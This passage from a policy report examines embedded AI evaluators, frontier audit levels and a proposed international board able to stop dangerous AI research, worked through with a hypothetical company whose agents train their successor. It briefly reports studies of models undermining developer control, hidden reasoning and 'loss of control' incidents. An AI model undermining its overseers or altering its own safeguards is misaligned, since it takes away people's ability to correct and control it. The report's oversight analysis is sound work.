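| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Data, code and models needed to test four agreed claims |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No approval needed; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
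| Power to stop work | None | None |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. An evaluator that needs such approval has a reason to avoid conclusions that might lose it the next contract.

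At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. It will test whether training rewards such behaviour, whether evaluations can provoke it, whether it has occurred when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the deal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other assessors' tasks. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

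In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

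Apollo is also limited in how it can use those conversations, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a system for monitoring AI agents was switched off for a week in August, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if Apollo could establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the missing information was.

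Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking to evaluators, since employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less.

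Companies also choose their own evaluators, and only a few organisations can do the work. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the October negotiations, the parties discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. If such a rule applied to whole organisations, companies would quickly run out of qualified reviewers. It would also prevent METR from noticing that two companies had judged the same risk differently.

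### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" of an AI company could mean a week spent testing one model or months spent examining the whole organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend mainly on how much the auditors must take on trust and how much of the company they examine.

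At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly comment on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole organisation, including those from AI systems that only its staff use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

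Auditors at level 3 would take fewer of the company's claims for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception. To reach level 4, they might have to prove that the model they tested is the one the company runs, that nobody has deleted logs, and that the company isn't training a second version in a data centre they haven't seen. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is feasible yet. This is a problem for any international agreement, because governments that distrust each other would presumably want something close to level 4 before relying on an audit of a foreign company.

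METR's access at Anthropic seems close to level 2 on the questions METR examines. Apollo's work at OpenAI is harder to classify, because Apollo has deep access to unreleased models but its four claims cover only one kind of risk. A level 2 audit would also have to cover, for example, whether thieves could steal the models.

The proposal also deals with weaknesses that have appeared since September. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and give the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. If Anthropic did this, it could show a regulator the evidence it withholds from the public without publishing a guide for competitors. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the US accounting watchdog does with financial auditors. Findings would expire when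 the facts behind them changed.

Some of the more than 40 contributors to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to ask who would pay for the audits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Brundage and colleagues want to explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, but they do not propose letting auditors halt the work if they find a serious danger.

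### Whether anyone could stop a private project in several countries

Suppose a company called Calder Systems has offices in California, London and Singapore. It plans to let AI agents design and train their own successor with almost no human involvement, and it will pay for everything itself.

| Reviewer | Could it stop Calder's project? |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | No; they could only describe the risk |
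| University ethics board | No; no university takes part and the project has no human subjects |
| NeurIPS | No; it could only reject a paper about the finished work |
| EU ethics appraisal | No; Calder has not applied for a grant |
| Embedded evaluators | No; they could publish a warning, with redactions |
| Calder's own safety committee | Yes, at all three offices, if the directors have given it that power |

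The only reviewer that could refuse the project in more than one country is Calder's own committee. Calder's directors appoint its members and could replace them if they disliked the decision. Evaluators might still influence the directors through publicity. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic led to calls for new laws on AI systems that build their successors, and a company about to sell shares has reason to worry about such headlines. Calder could avoid that pressure by not inviting evaluators.

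Governments and courts have more power than any of these reviewers. When the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off worldwide. But the order concerned finished models, and it affected other countries only because the developer was American. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court might restrict what OpenAI does next, but the lawsuit came months after the attack on Hugging Face.

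If the US government prohibited Calder's project, a separate company in Singapore could start the same experiment on its own computers. Singapore's government would have to decide for itself whether to stop the experiment, and might not have access to the confidential evidence that had persuaded the US government.

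## Proposals for an international board that could stop dangerous AI research

A national ban on an experiment does not stop a company in another country from running it, and the obvious remedy is a board with authority in both countries. No such board exists for AI, but the idea is gaining support. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the September call for an international institution by late October 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), say they want an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing development because they do not exist yet. The heads of Nvidia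 and Meta would rather continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. None of these texts explains how an international body would decide about a particular project.

### What earlier reviewers could control

The World Health Organization (WHO) comes closest to running such a board, but only for smallpox. The disease no longer exists in nature, and the only known stocks of live virus are in two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. Since 1999, scientists who want to experiment on the virus have had to submit a proposal for review by a WHO expert committee, and WHO teams inspect both laboratories. The WHO cannot force the United States or Russia to comply. The arrangement has probably lasted because there are only two laboratories to inspect and each government wants the other's inspected.

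Even this control has gaps. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. Two years later, Canadian scientists assembled horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by post. WHO rules forbid making smallpox this way, but its inspectors visit only the two official laboratories.

In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules the next year, and its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed the most worrying proposals. A university that broke the rules could lose its federal grants. Companies did not have to follow them, though many did. The NIH relaxed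 the rules as experience grew and the feared accidents did not happen. This system worked in a small field where most researchers depended on the same funder and hardly anyone had a product to sell, whereas frontier AI developers pay for their own research and compete for customers.

The US government has had more trouble with research that makes pathogens more dangerous. In 2011, its advisers had to decide whether two teams should publish their experiments, after the teams had already made bird flu viruses that spread between ferrets. The government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014. In 2017 it introduced a review before funding, but the health department's reviewers saw only the projects that a funding agency referred to them, and by early 2023 they had received three. The review did not cover privately funded work. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to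 replace the policy.

Nuclear inspectors have wider reach but do not approve research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a country's nuclear material with its declared records. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the agency. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the sites it had declared, and the agency later sought broader access. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea, but the country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

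### Five ways to place the decision

Proposals for AI differ on who would make the decision. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium of developers and outside evaluators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals, including framework conventions, and adds its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research itself. In the table, "compute" means the number of calculations used to train a model.

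| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Power | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | A country's oversight falls below agreed minimum standards | An international AI organisation | Refuse to certify the country | Members block imports that contain its AI, and may withhold chips |
| Evaluation consortium | A frontier model may pose large-scale risks | Developers and outside evaluators | Coordinate tests and responses to bad results | Depends on developers and regulators |
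| Treaty with audits | Training exceeds a compute threshold | A network of government safety institutes | Pause development | Member states |
| Framework convention | Left to later agreements | Member governments | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements; access to markets could reward members |
| Research restrictions | Research would advance frontier AI or endanger verification | A coalition of countries | Prohibit the research | Diplomacy and economic sanctions to begin with |

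Certification is the most developed answer to the enforcement problem. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write trade restrictions against offenders into its own law to be certified. A government that wanted to spare an offender would then have to change its law, whereas sanctions usually require governments to agree before they act. But the certifying organisation would judge only whether a country's regulator, such as Singapore's, was strict enough, and would never examine individual projects. The plan also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a state could avoid the standards by moving a project to its defence ministry.

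The safety institutes in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty could pause a developer after auditing its models, security and management. They would first need to agree on a threshold for training compute. The proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ calculations would exceed all but the highest of the four figures listed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) goes further than audits and would ban all training above the threshold.

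An institute that wants to order a pause also needs evidence that the model is dangerous, but current tests provide limited evidence. A model may answer difficult biology questions and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon, while one that passes every safety test may be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal that would make developers show their models are safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must, although the proposal acknowledges that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

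Governments could probably agree on a framework convention sooner, because they would settle the general aims first and negotiate the difficult duties later. Climate negotiators did this in 1992, but their first protocol with binding emissions targets did not take effect until 2005. One proposed convention for AI includes nine possible protocols. Until adequate safeguards exist, it would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk, which negotiators would still have to define.

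Only the last proposal in the table would directly cover experiments that need little compute. It aims to leave safe, specialised AI alone, and would treat new AI methods in a developer's work as evidence of forbidden research. However, researchers may use the same method to make a medical model more accurate and a general-purpose model more capable. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also proposes an international body to restrict research, and acknowledges that separating benign from dangerous work is difficult.

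### The gaps in the Future of Life Institute's tracker

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online tracker, divides international governance into seven parts: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutions. An undated version finds no initiatives for emergency response or compliance mechanisms.

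The tracker's judgement on compliance still holds at the global level. The EU can enforce its AI Act in 27 countries, and the Council of Europe's convention provides for monitoring but is not in force. The tracker's judgement on emergencies needs updating, because the United States and China have since agreed on a channel for incidents and the Paris Call's signatories have promised early warnings. Neither arrangement includes the power to stop dangerous research.

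This version of the tracker also lists the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue as "forthcoming", although both now exist, as does the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Future of Life Institute revamped its governance pages in mid-2026, according to its *What does global governance of AI look like?*, so its current ratings may differ. The new institutions provide some of the missing discussion and advice, but they cannot verify compliance or refuse a project.

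### A board, step by step

Suppose governments agree to create a board with that power, and Calder Systems, the hypothetical company that wants AI agents to design and train their own successor, must apply to it. The rules below are one possible design for the board.

Calder must submit its plan if the training will exceed a compute threshold, if AI agents will train or alter other models without a person approving each step, or if the work is meant to produce a dangerous ability such as breaking into networks. The board adds related training runs together, since Calder could otherwise avoid the threshold by dividing one large run into 400 small ones. The plan describes the purpose, the maximum compute, the location of the chips, what the agents may do alone, how Calder will contain them and which results will make it stop. It omits code and the model's detailed design. Calder submits the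 plan once, to the regulator in the country where its main computers are, and the regulator forwards it to the board.

The board draws seven reviewers by lot from a pool of about 200. It excludes anyone who has worked for Calder or a direct competitor in the past three years, or has money in either, and allows at most two reviewers from Calder's home country. A separate council sets the general rules and takes no part in individual cases. Its members could come from the groups that Trager and colleagues suggest for their organisation's board: technical experts, civil society, and countries with and without leading AI developers.

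Four of the seven votes are enough to stop a project, and no government has a veto. The reviewers can also approve a project with conditions, such as requiring a Calder employee to authorise every training run the agents propose.

The panel has 30 days from receiving a complete file and can take another 30 if it gives reasons. The Future of Life Institute reports that a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review for certain frontier models before release, so there is a precedent for a month's delay. If the panel misses the deadline, the project waits and the board must appoint a new panel within a week. Automatic approval would be better for Calder, but governments that disliked the board could then defeat it by cutting its budget so that panels missed their deadlines.

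To protect Calder's secrets, reviewers read the file in a secure room at the national regulator and take no copies. The board publishes the vote, the general type of danger and any conditions. Calder can appeal to a second panel of seven different reviewers, with new evidence or a safer plan, but the project remains stopped during the appeal. Member governments can also appeal against an approval, because otherwise the second panel could correct only wrongful refusals.

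If the board refuses permission, national law has to make it illegal for Calder to continue at any of its offices, and chip suppliers and cloud companies have to cut off any developer that continues anyway. National inspectors check computing records and interview staff, and the board's inspectors check the national inspectors' work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 types of mechanism that could help verify limits on research. It does not specify which research to restrict, which inspectors would need to know before they could start.

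### What happens to 1,000 projects

Imagine that developers submit 1,000 projects a year and 10 of them are dangerous. The board catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the rest:

Dangerous projects stopped: 0.90 × 10 = 9

Dangerous projects missed: 10 − 9 = 1

Harmless projects stopped: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, or about 50

Although the board judges most projects correctly, roughly 85 per cent of the projects it stops are harmless. Developers would have good reason to complain, and governments would face steady pressure to weaken the rules. Because the board stops 5.5 harmless projects for every dangerous one, it is worth having only if the average dangerous project threatens more than 5.5 times the loss from stopping a harmless one. A project that could start a pandemic easily meets that threshold, but one that might produce slightly more convincing spam probably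 doesn't.

Appeals would help considerably. If every developer appeals, and the second panel releases 80 per cent of the harmless projects and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, about 10 harmless and eight dangerous projects remain stopped. Two dangerous projects then go ahead instead of one.

The voting rule also changes the balance. Suppose each reviewer votes to stop a dangerous project 80 per cent of the time and a harmless one 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Before any appeals, the results would be:

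| Votes needed to stop, out of seven | Dangerous projects stopped, of 10 | Harmless projects stopped, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.95 | 147 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 33 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 5 |

These figures flatter the board, because real reviewers read the same file and tend to make the same mistakes.

More accurate reviewers cannot make up for projects that are never submitted. If the developers of four of the 10 dangerous projects don't submit them, a board that catches 90 per cent of the other six stops 5.4 and misses 4.6. A board that caught all six would still miss four. The American pathogen reviewers, who received three projects in about five years, had this problem however good their judgement was.

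Finding enough reviewers would also be hard. If seven people each spent a week on every project, reviewing 1,000 projects a year would take 7,000 working weeks, or about 150 people working full time. By comparison, METR's team inside Anthropic has six people. A quick first check could clear the simplest cases, provided it did not let dangerous projects through.

### Objections to the board

Biologists need the virus to study live smallpox, but an AI researcher can test an idea on rented computers and email the result to a colleague. Supporters of controls reply that training a frontier model still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and come from a concentrated supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the number of people with the necessary skills at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough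 that inspectors could learn a lot from interviews and whistleblowers.

A computing threshold works well for large training runs, but it does not cover discoveries that reduce the computation needed for training. If a dangerous model needs 4 × 10²⁵ calculations today and better methods halve that number every year, a developer could train it with 10²⁵ in two years. The board could keep lowering its threshold, but it would then have to review more and more ordinary projects. Nobody has a convincing way to control a discovery that a small team can make on modest equipment and publish the same day.

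Governments and companies may also refuse to let foreigners see their most valuable research. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections of companies to national regulators, so that the international organisation examines only the regulators. They warn that states might otherwise use monitoring to obtain a developer's technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for confidential ways to verify claims about frontier AI. For instance, a developer might prove how much compute it used without revealing what it trained.

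Such methods suit claims that inspectors can check with a number or a yes-or-no answer. Calder's reviewers have to judge whether a plan is dangerous, and the detail that makes it dangerous may be the one competitors most want. If Calder leaves it out, the reviewers may approve something they do not understand. The secure room lowers the risk of a leak, but reviewers will still remember what they read. This objection remains largely unanswered for research plans.

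The complaint that review is too slow is easier to deal with. A developer that spends months preparing a large training run can apply while it prepares, so a 30-day review need not delay it much. Automated research is a harder case, since AI agents might try hundreds of ideas in that month. The board could approve limits instead of individual experiments: the agents may use only a set amount of compute, may not change their own safeguards, and must stop if a test shows a specified ability. This would work as long as reviewers foresee the danger when they write the limits and monitoring stops the agents quickly.

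Members might also protect their own companies or use the board against foreign rivals. Random selection, conflict-of-interest rules and published votes would make this harder in individual cases, as they do in courts, but would do less to prevent pressure on the board as a whole. OpenAI has supported a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The two countries might well demand vetoes as a condition of joining. They could then exempt their own developers, which run most of the projects the board would review. No voting rule solves this problem, because the two countries may stay out if they are denied vetoes.

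Countries that stay out could then gain from the others' restraint. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. Countries would face the same problem under a board. If it stopped Calder for a year, a competitor outside its reach could use the year to catch up.

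Members could press outsiders to join by denying them chips, customers or access to the best models. OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a US-led forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Middle powers could try something similar without the United States. In a commentary that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries including India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits. That coalition would also need persuading, since India and Japan were not among the first signatories of the September call, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

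These incentives could bring in a small country that imports its chips and sells software abroad. They are much weaker against the United States, which has most of the leading developers, or China, with its large domestic market. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed therefore seek agreement between those two first and let other countries join later. So far, neither government has offered to let foreigners block its companies' projects. If Britain and Singapore joined a board without the United States, the board could stop Calder's work in London and Singapore, but Calder could move the project to its California office.
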